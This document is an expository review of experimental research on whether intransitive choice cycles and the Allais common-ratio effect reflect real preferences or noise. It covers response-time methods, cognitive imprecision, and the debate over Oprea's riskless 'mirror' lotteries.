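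These results assume that nobody really changes their mind within a session, which is plausible because the students finished all 30 sessions within two hours. The model's predictions failed significantly for three of the 22 students, including the one who settled into a cycle, although no plausible slip rate would produce 192 matching answers. A stable pattern may still be a mistake, since five other students, all with transitive preferences, usually chose a gamble that paid less than its alternative on some colors and more on none.

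### Cycles in Tversky's experiment and its replications

In a 2024 paper, Ranyard and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and four replications with equivalent gambles, replacing the threshold rule with a gradual one. In their main model, a person weighs a larger prize against a better chance of winning. The strength of preference for the larger prize is a₀ + a₁d, where d is the number of steps between the gambles, from 1 to 4. A logistic curve converts this strength into the probability of choosing the larger prize. If the strength is positive for small d and negative for large d, the person prefers the larger prize between neighboring gambles and the better chance between distant ones, which produces a cycle.

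For the student described earlier, the best fit is 2.52 − 0.98d. The model uses these two numbers to predict the student's choices from all ten pairs. The predicted rates of taking the larger prize are 82% at one step, 64% at two, 40% at three and 20% at four, close to the actual rates of about 81%, 65%, 43% and 15%.

Models of this kind that violate weak stochastic transitivity fitted the choices of six of Tversky's eight students well. Ranyard and colleagues also compared models using Bayes factors, which measure how well each model predicts the data and penalize models flexible enough to fit almost anything. For three of the six students, the Bayes factors strongly favored a model that violates both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality.

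Breaking both conditions is much stronger evidence of a cycle than breaking one. Suppose a person's ranking varies and the person also slips on each pair at some rate below 50%, whichever option they prefer at the time. Slips pull the frequency of each choice toward 50%, so if the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time each, slips can only have lowered those three frequencies. Without slips, a mixture of rankings cannot make the three add up to more than 2. So if all three are above 50% and their sum is above 2, changing rankings and slips of this kind cannot explain them, even together. In the data that Ranyard and colleagues analyzed, 99 of 900 sets of three gambles, ten for each of 90 people, broke both conditions. Some of these will be due to chance, since each frequency comes from a limited number of choices.

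Cycles caused by noise should not recur in the same people, so Ranyard and colleagues also tested whether cycles were predictable. In four of the studies, they or the original researchers used a person's choices in one part of the experiment to predict whether that person would choose in cycles in another. A cyclical model fit best for 19 of the 29 people predicted to cycle. In the two studies that also followed the people not predicted to cycle, a cyclical model fit best for only four of 31.

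There is less support for Tversky's threshold rule than for his cycles. Among the 41 people whose choices best supported a cyclical model, the Bayes factors favored gradual weighing for 31, a threshold for four and neither for six. Birnbaum had already reported a direct test of the threshold rule. If two gambles offer the same chance of winning the larger prize, people who follow the rule should decide by the prizes, whatever that chance is. But 95% of people preferred a gamble with a 5% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25 to one with a 5% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25. When the researchers raised the chance to 95% in both gambles, only 7% preferred the first. Birnbaum suspected that any real cycles came from perception, because people may treat two pie charts that look alike as showing the same probability.

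### Response times

All these tests can go wrong on pairs where errors tend to favor the worse option. For example, suppose A is better than B by 1 unit for a person, and noise adds 2 units in favor of B on 60% of trials and 3 units in favor of A on the other 40%. The noise averages zero, but the person chooses B 60% of the time.

Response times can expose such cases, because people generally decide more slowly when two options seem nearly equal. Psychologists have observed this in judgments of physical quantities since the early twentieth century, and economists later found it in choices about risk and delay. In the example, B seems better by only 1 unit when the person chooses B, and A seems better by 4 units when the person chooses A, so the choices of B should be slower. That slowness would hint that the majority choice is the mistake.

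Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer turned this idea into a theorem in 2021. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, extended it to cycles. Let F_A(t) be the share of a person's choices of A that took no longer than t seconds, and F_B(t) the same for B. The data reveal that the person prefers A, or is at least indifferent, if

P(A,B) · F_A(t) ≥ P(B,A) · F_B(t) for every t.

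The two sides are the share of all trials in which the person chose A within t seconds and the share in which they chose B within t seconds. If A's share is at least as large as B's at every t, the person prefers A or is indifferent. If A's share is also larger at some t, the person strictly prefers A.

This is because a choice within t seconds means that the chosen option seemed better by at least some amount. If A leads at every time limit, then advantages above any given size favor A at least as often as B, so the average advantage cannot favor B. The noise averages zero, so the average advantage is the true one. In the example above, A leads among the fast choices but B leads overall, so neither option meets the condition and the data reveal no preference. The method can leave many pairs undecided, but researchers don't need to know the shape of the noise to use it.

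Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look for cycles by letting the strength of preference for A over B be any number, not necessarily a difference between two utilities, and applying the condition to each pair separately. If the data reveal that a person prefers A to B, B to C and C strictly to A, no transitive preference with noise that averages zero can explain the data. Changing rankings can't explain the cycle either, because a person whose utilities vary still has an average utility for each option, and averages cannot form a cycle.

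They applied the method to two existing sets of choices between gambles, one by Davis-Stober and colleagues and one by Kalenscher and colleagues. The second is also one of the four replications that Ranyard and colleagues analyzed. For a rough first check, a person's choice between two gambles counted as fast if its average time was below that person's median. If cycles came from close calls, most cycles would include at least one slow choice. In the first set, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 20.6% of potential cycles on average, and in 54% of these violations every choice was fast. In the second, the figures were 15.4% and 90%. If speed were unrelated to cycles, every choice would be fast in at most about one in eight violations.

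Using their full method, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial proportion of the violations reflect real cyclical preferences. Any cycle the method reveals also violates weak stochastic transitivity, so the 20.6% and 15.4% are upper limits on the share of potential cycles it could show to be real. In the most common cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected the large one they added up to. In their example, which reverses Tversky's cycle, people repeatedly give up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much worse chance for a much larger prize.

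Their conclusion that no model of noise can explain these cycles depends on two assumptions. The first is that response time depends only on how much better the chosen option seems at that moment. A person who answers quickly out of habit, without a strong preference, would violate this assumption. The second is that noise averages zero on every pair. If a person misreads a particular pair of gambles the same way each time, the method will count the misreading as part of the person's preference.

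### How many people have cyclical preferences?

Estimates of how many people have truly cyclical preferences depend on who is tested and whom researchers count as cyclical. In 2007, Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested 327 people on modified versions of Tversky's gambles and estimated that 1% were truly cyclical over one set of three gambles. Ranyard and colleagues count a person as cyclical if the best-supported model implies a cycle in any of ten sets of three. This criterion gives a much higher figure, 35% of the 116 people in their five studies, but that figure counts 26 people as having no cycles even though researchers had screened them out and there are no data for them.

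The three studies that did not screen people give a fairer figure. A cyclical model had the most support for 31 of their 77 participants (40%), and for 19 of the 77 (25%) the model also violated the triangle inequality. The results varied widely, from four of 18 people in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues to 16 of 30 in the one by Kalenscher and colleagues. In Birnbaum's experiment, the share was seven of 22 (32%), but only two of the 22 gave cyclical answers more often than any transitive pattern.

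The evidence therefore supports real cycles in a minority of people, perhaps a quarter to two fifths, and usually only for some gambles or some of the time. These rates come from gambles that researchers designed to produce cycles, so cycles are probably rarer in ordinary choices.

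## Is the Allais pattern a real preference or a by-product of noise?

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais challenged expected utility theory with two examples, each a pair of choices that people may answer in a way the theory forbids. One of them is the common-ratio effect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave it its standard form in 1979, with these options:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
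|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: $3,000 for certain | B: an 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Second choice | C: a 25% chance of $3,000 | D: a 20% chance of $4,000 |

In their experiment, 80% of people chose A over B, but 65% chose D over C.

The second choice is the first with both winning probabilities cut to a quarter. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, a person who follows expected utility theory prefers A to B when u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000), and C to D when 0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.2 × u($4,000). The second inequality is the first multiplied by 0.25, so anyone who prefers A must also prefer C, however much they value the extra $1,000. Choosing A and D therefore violates the theory, as does choosing B and C, the reverse common-ratio effect.

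In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) collected 143 versions of the experiment from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations in all. In each version they compared the number of people who chose A and D with the number who chose B and C. They found the standard effect in 59.4% of the versions, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse in 10.5%.

### How noise could produce the pattern

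The economist Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that this comparison can mislead, because scaling down the probabilities also makes the choice closer. Suppose a person follows expected utility theory but chooses with logistic noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Let d be the difference in expected utility between A and B, measured in units of the noise. If all the winning probabilities shrink by a factor r, so does the difference, and

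P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), but P(C over D) = 1 / (1 + e^−rd).

If the person chooses A 80% of the time, d is 1.39. With r = 1/4, the difference between C and D is only 0.35, so the person chooses C about 59% of the time. If the two answers are independent, the person chooses A and D in about 33% of pairs (0.80 × 0.41) and B and C in about 12% (0.20 × 0.59). The Allais pattern is almost three times as common as its reverse, although the person's values never changed.

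The gap between the two patterns always equals P(A) − P(C), here 21 points, so counting patterns tests whether people choose A exactly as often as C. Noise of this kind makes those two rates differ for anyone who isn't indifferent. For someone who chooses B 80% of the time, it produces the reverse effect. Experimenters have mostly used problems in which the majority prefers the sure sum, so noise would usually have pushed their results toward the standard effect. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the effect is more likely when r is small and when the sure sum is close to the larger prize. Noise would produce both results, but so would a real preference for certainty.

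However, this kind of noise can only shrink the difference between C and D, not reverse it, so a person who prefers A will still choose C at least half the time. For one person, or for a group whose members share the same values, the noise cannot produce the 65% majority for D that Kahneman and Tversky found.

### Asking for values instead of choices

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid the problem by asking people to state amounts of money. One question asks what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000. The other asks what prize, offered with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility theory the two amounts are the same. Someone with a real common-ratio preference might answer $2,800 to the first and $3,200 to the second. In the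 standard problem, where the smaller prize is $3,000, that person would choose the sure $3,000 (A) over the 80% chance of $4,000, but the 20% chance of $4,000 (D) over the 25% chance of $3,000.

Noise makes both answers vary, and probably makes the second vary more. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, this variation does not move the center of the answers. In choices, by contrast, noise pulls the share of people picking each option toward 50%. An experimenter can therefore compare the two average amounts (the mean test) or count how often the second is higher than the first (the sign test). In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same participants the usual choices and showed how noise can produce the common-ratio effect even in people who do not have the preference.

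### Measuring response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, agree that noise could have produced the choice frequencies in earlier experiments. To look for an underlying preference, they used the response-time method that researchers have also used to identify cycles. At the University of Zurich, 115 students chose 11 times from each of 18 pairs of gambles, with other questions between the repeats. One pair offered 16 Swiss francs for sure or an 80% chance of 21 francs. A matching pair divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 16 francs or a 20% chance of 21.

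The method revealed a preference in 89.5% of cases on average. Among students whose preferences it revealed in both pairs, the share preferring the riskier option was:

| Set | Certainty pair | Scaled-down pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 61% |
| 2 | 12% | 65% |
| 3 | 14% | 52% |

As with cycles, these results do not depend on the shape of the noise if the method's two assumptions hold. But with only 11 answers per pair, some students could meet the condition by chance. Going by raw counts, a student who had no preference and answered at random speeds would meet it for one gamble or the other about 45% of the time. Chance would produce each result equally often, so if nobody who preferred the sure sum had a real preference in the scaled-down pair, those students would split about evenly there. Adding the few who preferred the riskier option all along would bring its share to between 54% and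 57%. The actual share was higher than that in the first two sets, but only 52% in the third.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also offer a reason why McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a real preference. The sign test requires errors in valuations to be symmetric, but experiments on preference reversal have repeatedly found that valuations are biased relative to choices. If the two valuations are biased differently, the errors could hide a real preference.

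### What kind of noise?

In April 2026, Echenique and Tserenjigmid questioned the noise objection in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. The objection assumes that a person works out the expected utility of a whole gamble and then adds an error of the same typical size, however small the chance of winning. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer random expected utility, a model in which the value a person places on each prize varies from moment to moment. Someone who at a given moment prefers $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 would also prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000, and the same holds for the opposite preference. The person therefore chooses C exactly as often as A. Under this model, any real difference between the two rates is evidence against expected utility theory, and most of the versions that Blavatskyy and colleagues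 collected count against it.

They favor this model because they find additive noise a strange way to represent someone who follows expected utility theory. With the error added, the person's ranking at any given moment almost never obeys the theory. Additive noise can also lead a person to choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. In one of their examples, a person with additive noise never chooses $10 for certain over a 90% chance of $30, but chooses a 25% chance of $10 over a 22.5% chance of $30 21% of the time.

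Some evidence on the other side comes from the Zurich experiment, where the response-time method revealed preferences in 93% of certainty pairs and 86% of scaled-down pairs. This suggests more noise in the scaled-down pairs, whereas random expected utility implies that people are no less consistent in them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that the difference may have nothing to do with scaling, because a sure sum has fewer outcomes to think about and is easier to value.

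### Biases in valuations

Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that, under additive noise, the mean test can give almost any result for a person who follows expected utility theory, because utility is curved. Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root, and the person names the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $100. The utility of $100 is 10, so the gamble is worth 8 units of utility, which is the utility of $64. If noise is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the person answers $81 or $49, and the average is $65. When both probabilities are a quarter as large, the person names the prize that is as good at a 25% chance as $100 is at a 20% chance. The same noise then shifts the utility of the answer by four units instead of one, so the answers are $144 and $16, and the average is $80. The experimenter would see a common-ratio preference that the person doesn't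 have.

The bias reverses if the question asks for the larger prize instead of the sure sum, for instance how large a prize would make a 40% chance of winning it as good as $4. Noise again raises the average answer when the probabilities shrink, but here a higher answer means that the person finds the risky gamble less attractive.

A 2014 experiment by Castillo and Eil fits this prediction. McGranaghan and colleagues (2022) list its averages in the appendix to an earlier draft of their paper. People valued a 40% chance of $10 at $3.95 on average. The matching amount was $3.98 when all the probabilities were halved and $4.41 when they were cut to a quarter. For the question about the larger prize, the averages were $9.77, $9.95 and $10.22. A common-ratio preference would make the first series rise and the second fall. Both rose, as they would if the only cause were noise combined with curved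 utility.

The sign test does better in the square-root example. If the two errors are independent, the second answer is higher than the first exactly half the time. But errors in related questions may not be independent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that two errors can be linked so that one answer is slightly higher than the other nine times out of ten and much lower the tenth time, even though each error alone is as likely to be positive as negative. The sign test would then indicate a strong preference that isn't there, or miss a real one.

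### The majority test

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend testing whether people choose A more than half the time and C less than half, which is stricter than testing whether they choose A more often than C. They prove that noise alone cannot produce this switch under additive noise, random expected utility, or the assumptions that McGranaghan and colleagues used. The result also holds when people misperceive probabilities, as long as the misperceptions are symmetric around the truth.

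By this test, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each figure is 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower rate of the common-ratio effect to the choice of gambles. Earlier experimenters mostly used problems where the sure sum was between 75% and 100% of the gamble's expected value, while McGranaghan and colleagues tried a wider range.

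To show how much this matters, they calculated the choices of an imaginary person who obeys Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, the person showed the common-ratio effect in only 383 (10.5%), and in all of those the sure sum was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected value. This explains why the effect would be rare in a broad sample of gambles, but not why the reverse was equally common in McGranaghan and colleagues' data, because the imaginary person never showed the reverse.

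The majority test can also mislead, because its proofs apply to one person's repeated choices or to people who share the same preferences. In most of the 143 designs, each person answered each question once, and people differ in how much risk they like. Suppose that four fifths of a group choose like the person in the logistic example, taking A 80% of the time and C 59% of the time, while the rest like risk so much that they always choose B and D. Then 64% of the group's choices are for A but only 47% are for C, so the majority switches from A to D even though everyone follows expected utility theory with noise. The 41% may therefore include some designs in which nobody has a common-ratio preference.

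### How far can noise lower the share choosing C?

Even in a mixed group, additive noise cannot cut the share of people choosing the safer option by more than half when the probabilities shrink. Everyone who prefers A still chooses C at least half the time. Everyone who prefers B chooses C more often than A, because noise raises their low rate of choosing the safer option toward 50%. The 2022 appendix derives this limit and another for looser noise, which may affect one choice more than the other as long as each person chooses the option they prefer at least half the time. With this looser noise, the share can fall by up to 50 percentage points.

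The predicted share choosing C depends heavily on these assumptions. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, 80% chose A and 35% chose C. With 80% choosing A, the share choosing C should be 80% under random expected utility, 59% under logistic noise in a group of similar people, at least 40% under additive noise in any group, and at least 30% under the loosest assumption. The observed 35% contradicts the first two predictions and is compatible with the fourth. It is slightly below the third, but the gap could be sampling error.

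Some other experiments give a clearer answer. The counts that Blavatskyy and colleagues list for each design include these three:

| Problem before scaling | Probabilities scaled to | People | Chose safer option before | Chose safer option after | Floor, additive noise | Floor, loosest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50, or a 50% chance of $100 | 1/50 | 740 | 90% | 35% | 45% | 40% |
| $60, or an 80% chance of $100 | 1/4 | 192 | 85% | 30% | 43% | 35% |
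| $30, or an 80% chance of $40 | 1/20 | 137 | 93% | 31% | 46% | 43% |

In all three designs, the share fell 10 to 16 points below the floor for additive noise. That gap is too large to be sampling error, even for results picked from a list of 143, so expected utility theory with additive noise cannot account for them, whatever the mix of people. The shortfalls from the lower floor are smaller and could be chance, and most of the 143 designs lie above that floor.

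Results above the lower floor are weak evidence for expected utility theory, however, because the loosest noise assumption allows almost any result. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments with people who obey prospect theory. Only three of the results fell outside the range that this assumption allows, while the majority test correctly rejected expected utility theory in 9,727 of the experiments.

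The third design in the table also shows that a real effect can depend on presentation. When the same researchers presented the problem in a format that Blavatskyy and colleagues class as frequency form, 68% chose the safer gamble after scaling instead of 31%. Neither noise nor a fixed attitude to those probabilities and prizes can explain the 31%.

### Where the effect appears

In February 2026, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, reported a larger study that varied the gambles systematically. They recruited 2,102 people online and used 20 combinations of two quantities: the probability of the larger prize and the ratio r. The study also covered Allais's other example, the common-consequence effect, by building both from the same options:

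- A: $27 for certain
- B: a 90% chance of $35
- B′: a 9% chance of $35 and a 90% chance of $27
- C: a 10% chance of $27
- D: a 9% chance of $35

The choice between A and B and the choice between C and D form a common-ratio problem with r = 1/10. Replacing B with B′ makes it a common-consequence problem, because removing a 90% chance of $27 from both A and B′ leaves C and D. Under expected utility theory, preferences should not reverse between the two choices in either problem. B′ is also a mixture of A and B, with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B.

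For gambles close to the classic ones, with a high probability of the larger prize and a small r, average valuations showed the common-ratio effect. The effect grew as r fell and disappeared at the two largest values of r. The same team had found no systematic preference in 2024, but now found one over much of the range, usually a modest one. The same people's later choices showed the same average pattern, with more noise.

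The curvature bias is unlikely to have produced this result. The researchers describe asking people how large a prize, at a 9% chance, would be as good as a 10% chance of $27. If each extra dollar matters less than the last, as is usually assumed, additive noise pushes the average answer to such questions toward the reverse effect, but the researchers still found the standard one. Dean and Ortoleva had already obtained a similar result in 2019 with the same kind of question and the classic probabilities. On average, people needed a prize of $5.80 to find an 80% chance of winning as good as a certain $4, but only $5.27 to find a 20% chance as good as a 25% chance of $4.

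For gambles near the classic problem, the common-ratio effect remains after accounting for additive noise in a mixed group, random expected utility, and noise in valuations. The response-time results also support the effect, without assuming any particular shape of noise. But all of these tests allow only for unbiased errors, so a consistent misreading of small probabilities could still produce the effect. Whether people would want to correct that misreading is a separate question. None of the evidence supports the assumption, made by prospect theory and most of its rivals, that the common-ratio preference holds for all gambles.

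The common-consequence effect was less robust. In the 2026 study it was small when the larger prize was very likely and reversed substantially when the larger prize was less likely. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had found the common-consequence effect in two of their three sets of gambles. People in the 2026 study also preferred mixtures of a sure sum and a gamble to either alone, which fits the deliberate randomizing that Agranov and Ortoleva reported. Across much of the range, the average person showed a modest common-ratio effect, a reverse common-consequence effect and a preference for mixtures. No leading theory predicts this combination.

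Individuals differed widely around the averages. That combination was the most common among individuals, but it accounted for only 15% of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues compared repeated measurements of the same valuation and estimated that about half of the variation in answers came from lasting differences in preference.

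## Can imprecise thinking cause systematic bias, and can a mistake be told from a preference?

The tests for cycles and for the common-ratio effect allow for errors but assume that they favor neither option. The theory of cognitive imprecision explains how errors that start out random can end up consistently favoring one option. If the theory is right, some choices that those tests counted as real preferences may be mistakes.

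### How random errors become a bias

According to this theory, a person who reads a sum of money forms only a rough impression of its size, and the error grows with the amount. The mind then corrects the impression toward sums typical of the setting. The correction is sensible because an unusually large impression is more likely to come from an ordinary sum that seemed too big than from a huge sum that seemed too small. But it makes large sums seem smaller than they are, so people respond too weakly to differences between sums.

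Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, use imprecise impressions to explain why people turn down small gambles that are good on average, as well as the randomness in their choices. The usual explanation for turning down such gambles, that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, can't account for this much caution because a few dollars barely change anyone's wealth.

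For example, suppose a person values money linearly, so $22 is worth 2.2 times as much as $10. They can take $10 for certain or a 50% chance of $22. The gamble is the better choice because it is worth $11. Now suppose that $10 is the typical sum, and that the person's estimates shrink toward it, keeping only 80% of the distance on a logarithmic scale. An impression of $10 stays at $10, but an impression of $22 shrinks to 10 × 2.2^0.8, or about $18.79. Half of that is $9.40, so the person takes the sure $10. The prize would have to exceed $23.78 before the gamble looked better.

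The typical sum doesn't affect this result. If it were $5, the estimates would be $8.71 and $16.36, and half of $16.36 is still less than $8.71. The bias comes from the size of the correction, which depends on how noisy the impressions are. The best correction keeps a share σ²/(σ² + ν²) of the distance from the typical sum, where σ² is the variance of the sums that occur in the setting and ν² is the variance of the errors, both on the logarithmic scale. Keeping 80%, as in the example, is therefore best when the errors have a quarter of the variance of the sums.

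If impressions are typically off by about 25%, this person picks the better option only 41% of the time, so the majority of repeated answers would be right even less often. Khaw and colleagues nevertheless describe this behavior as an optimal decision rule, given the limits of the person's impressions. The correction loses money on this gamble but makes money on average over the whole range of sums. In a later paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), Khaw, Li and Woodford use cognitive noise to explain why people's attitudes to risk change with the size of the stakes, and why this change is larger when people put a dollar value on a gamble than when they choose between two options.

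### Uncertain people respond less to probabilities

The same correction could apply to probabilities. Suppose a person moves every uncertain probability two fifths of the way toward 50% but understands certainty correctly. A 10% chance then feels like 26%, and a 90% chance feels like 74%. If this person values money linearly, they would pay $6.50 for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50, and only $18.50 for a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50.

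This person would also show the common-ratio effect. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, the 80% chance of $4,000 feels like 68% and seems worth $2,720, so the person takes the sure $3,000. When both chances are divided by four, the 25% chance of $3,000 feels like 35% and seems worth $1,050, while the 20% chance of $4,000 feels like 32% and seems worth $1,280. The person now chooses the riskier gamble, despite wanting only to win as much as possible on average.

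Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, looked for evidence of this flattening by asking people how sure they were that they had made the best decision for themselves. People who reported more doubt, which the paper calls cognitive uncertainty, responded much less to changes in the probabilities, and their answers stayed closer to the middle of the range. Making the problems more complex had the same effect. Enke and Graeber found similar flattening when people revised their beliefs after seeing evidence and when they forecast economic variables. Risk preferences cannot easily explain the flattening in those tasks, because people were judging what is true rather than choosing what they want.

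But the link with doubt doesn't prove that flat responses are mistakes. A person may doubt a choice because two options are nearly equal. People who answer carelessly may also pick something near the middle, which would look like flattening even if they perceived the probabilities correctly.

### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024) looked for the same errors in a task with a right answer, in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. He described a lottery as 100 boxes of money, one of which would be opened at random. He also described a riskless version, called a mirror, which pays the total of all the boxes divided by 100. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25, while the mirror always pays $2.50. A participant who values the mirror at anything other than $2.50 has made a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

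People made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued mirrors in which few boxes held money and undervalued those in which most did, as if they were misweighting probabilities, although mirrors involve no probabilities. They also behaved as if they were averse to losses when they could not lose. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from expected value in lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated objects.

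Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed Oprea's data and blamed his results on a confusing design. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) summarizes their reanalysis and reports that 75% of participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Simonsohn gives more evidence of confusion on his blog, Data Colada. In Oprea's data, 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing 10% of $25 above 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even participants who made no comprehension errors were incoherent 12.4% of the time. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports that, with this way of eliciting values, 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below ten such boxes. It attributes most of the mirror errors to random choices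 by these participants.

Random answers could produce the pattern, just as random pricing errors inflate the prices of long shots, because most of the answer scale lies above the correct value for a 10% share of $25 and below it for a 90% share. But random answers can't explain every result in favor of prospect theory. If people simply choose between a sure $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, random answers push the result toward an even split, which hides any preference between the options. Simonsohn reports that Wu ran an experiment with such choices and found that people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently.

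Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responds that his critics got their result by switching from means to medians. Among the 25% of participants who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75% of individual errors went in that direction. He also argues that the comprehension questions were meant to teach. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before they could continue, and the share who erred on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 10% of participants gave answers that confused mirrors with lotteries on all three questions that could reveal this confusion.

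Oprea's best argument is that people who made more comprehension errors departed further from expected value in both tasks, by similar amounts. If the errors came from mistaking mirrors for lotteries, these people should have valued mirrors worse but lotteries no differently. Oprea infers that the errors mostly measure low effort, which is part of his own explanation. He also denies having claimed that people treat mirrors and lotteries identically. He relies on the correlation between a person's departures from expected value in the two tasks, which was about as strong among participants who made no comprehension errors.

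But the critics point out in the July 2025 revision of their comment that carelessness could also produce this correlation, because a person who picks middling values without thinking will do so for both mirrors and lotteries. Both sides therefore agree that low effort distorted many of the valuations. They disagree about how much it distorted earlier experiments, and the low rate of incoherent answers in those experiments favors the critics.

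### Three ways to look for bad choices

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods of detecting bad choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to work out the best option would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut may be the best use of a person's limited effort, even if someone with better tools could improve on the choice. This may be true of the person who takes $10 over a 50% chance of $22.

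In their main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure sum and a chance p of winning $30. The sure sum was always $1 above or below the gamble's expected value. In matching questions, the researchers cut both probabilities to a fifth, so the sure sum became a 20% chance of the same amount. People who completed a table describing each option before choosing took the sure sum 74% of the time. In the matching questions, they took the safer option 15 percentage points less often, a gap known as the common-ratio effect. Noise can produce this gap, but the researchers wanted to know whether each method would classify the choices behind it as improvable.

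The first method checks for misunderstanding by excluding the choices of people who made mistakes in the tables where they wrote down the probabilities and prizes. The second excludes choices that people made with little confidence. The third looks for the same pattern in a riskless task, as Oprea did. In this task, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which the researchers wrote as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30.

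| Method | What the researchers compared | Size of the common-ratio effect | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Choices with correct and incorrect tables | 15 points and 8 points | The effect does not come from misunderstanding |
| Low confidence | Choices with confidence of at least 50 out of 100 and below 50 | 19 points and −15 points | Choices that lack the effect are improvable |
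| Riskless task | Risky and riskless choices | 17 points and 14 points | Choices that show the effect are improvable |

The second and third methods therefore give contradictory results. The first supports neither result, but it misses many mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where one option always paid more, people who had filled in the table correctly made about a quarter of all the wrong choices. The tables may miss even more mistakes in risky choices. They would not detect the kind of cognitive imprecision described above, because someone can write "80%" in the right place and still treat it as 68%.

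### Why low confidence misleads

To find out what people mean by low confidence, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 other people to rate eight possible reasons for it. Four reasons, such as not having understood the options or having used a poor shortcut, implied that the person thought the choice could be better. The other four, such as being nearly indifferent, did not. In risky choices, a reason of the first kind got the top rating 22% of the time and one of the second kind 87% of the time (ties count toward both). The most common top reason, for 50% of choices, was that the person could not know what the chosen option would pay.

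This explains the odd result in the table. People who take a gamble are less confident because they may win nothing, so discarding low-confidence choices mostly discards choices of the riskier option. That raises the share of people choosing the sure sum and makes the common-ratio effect look larger.

Enke and Graeber disagree with this reading. In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (2026), they repeated the exercise with 206 people and again found that 49% of the top ratings went to not knowing what the option would pay. When they asked the people who had given this reason the top rating what they had meant, 74% said that the uncertain payoff had made it hard to tell which option was best for them. They also analyzed 948 choices between a sure sum and a gamble from an earlier study. The more a gamble's payoffs varied, the more often people contradicted themselves when they faced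 the same choice again.

Their evidence suggests that low confidence usually reflects doubt about the decision. But people can doubt a good decision or be confident in a bad one. Enke and Graeber accept this, and say their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about whether high uncertainty signals a mistake. They now suggest that many anomalies may come from people's imperfect information about their own best choice, rather than from mistakes or unusual preferences.

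### Why riskless tasks mislead

The third method has a problem because some people don't notice that the riskless task is riskless. Bernheim and colleagues found this in 12% of the riskless tables, where people wrote down different payments for different tickets. The common-ratio effect was 23 points in these cases and 4 points in the rest. People who think they face a lottery will apply their attitude to risk, so their answers can't show whether that attitude is a mistake.

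The researchers ran an experiment with 1,200 people based on Oprea's format, in which the payment was the average of all the tickets. In the first block of questions, people chose the option matching the sure sum 60% of the time when there was no risk. A reminder that the task involved no risk lowered this to 53%, close to the 50% that correct choices would produce. With real risk, the figures were 78% and 76%. People still chose the lower payment in 27% of the riskless tasks with the reminder, but these errors were now split roughly evenly between the two sides.

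These experiments also bear on Oprea's reply to his critics. People who made comprehension errors were more likely to misread the riskless tasks later, even though the researchers had corrected those errors. The common-ratio effect in risky tasks was slightly stronger among people who made no comprehension errors. A shared habit of careless shortcuts should have made it weaker in that group. Oprea's own data show the opposite pattern for lotteries.

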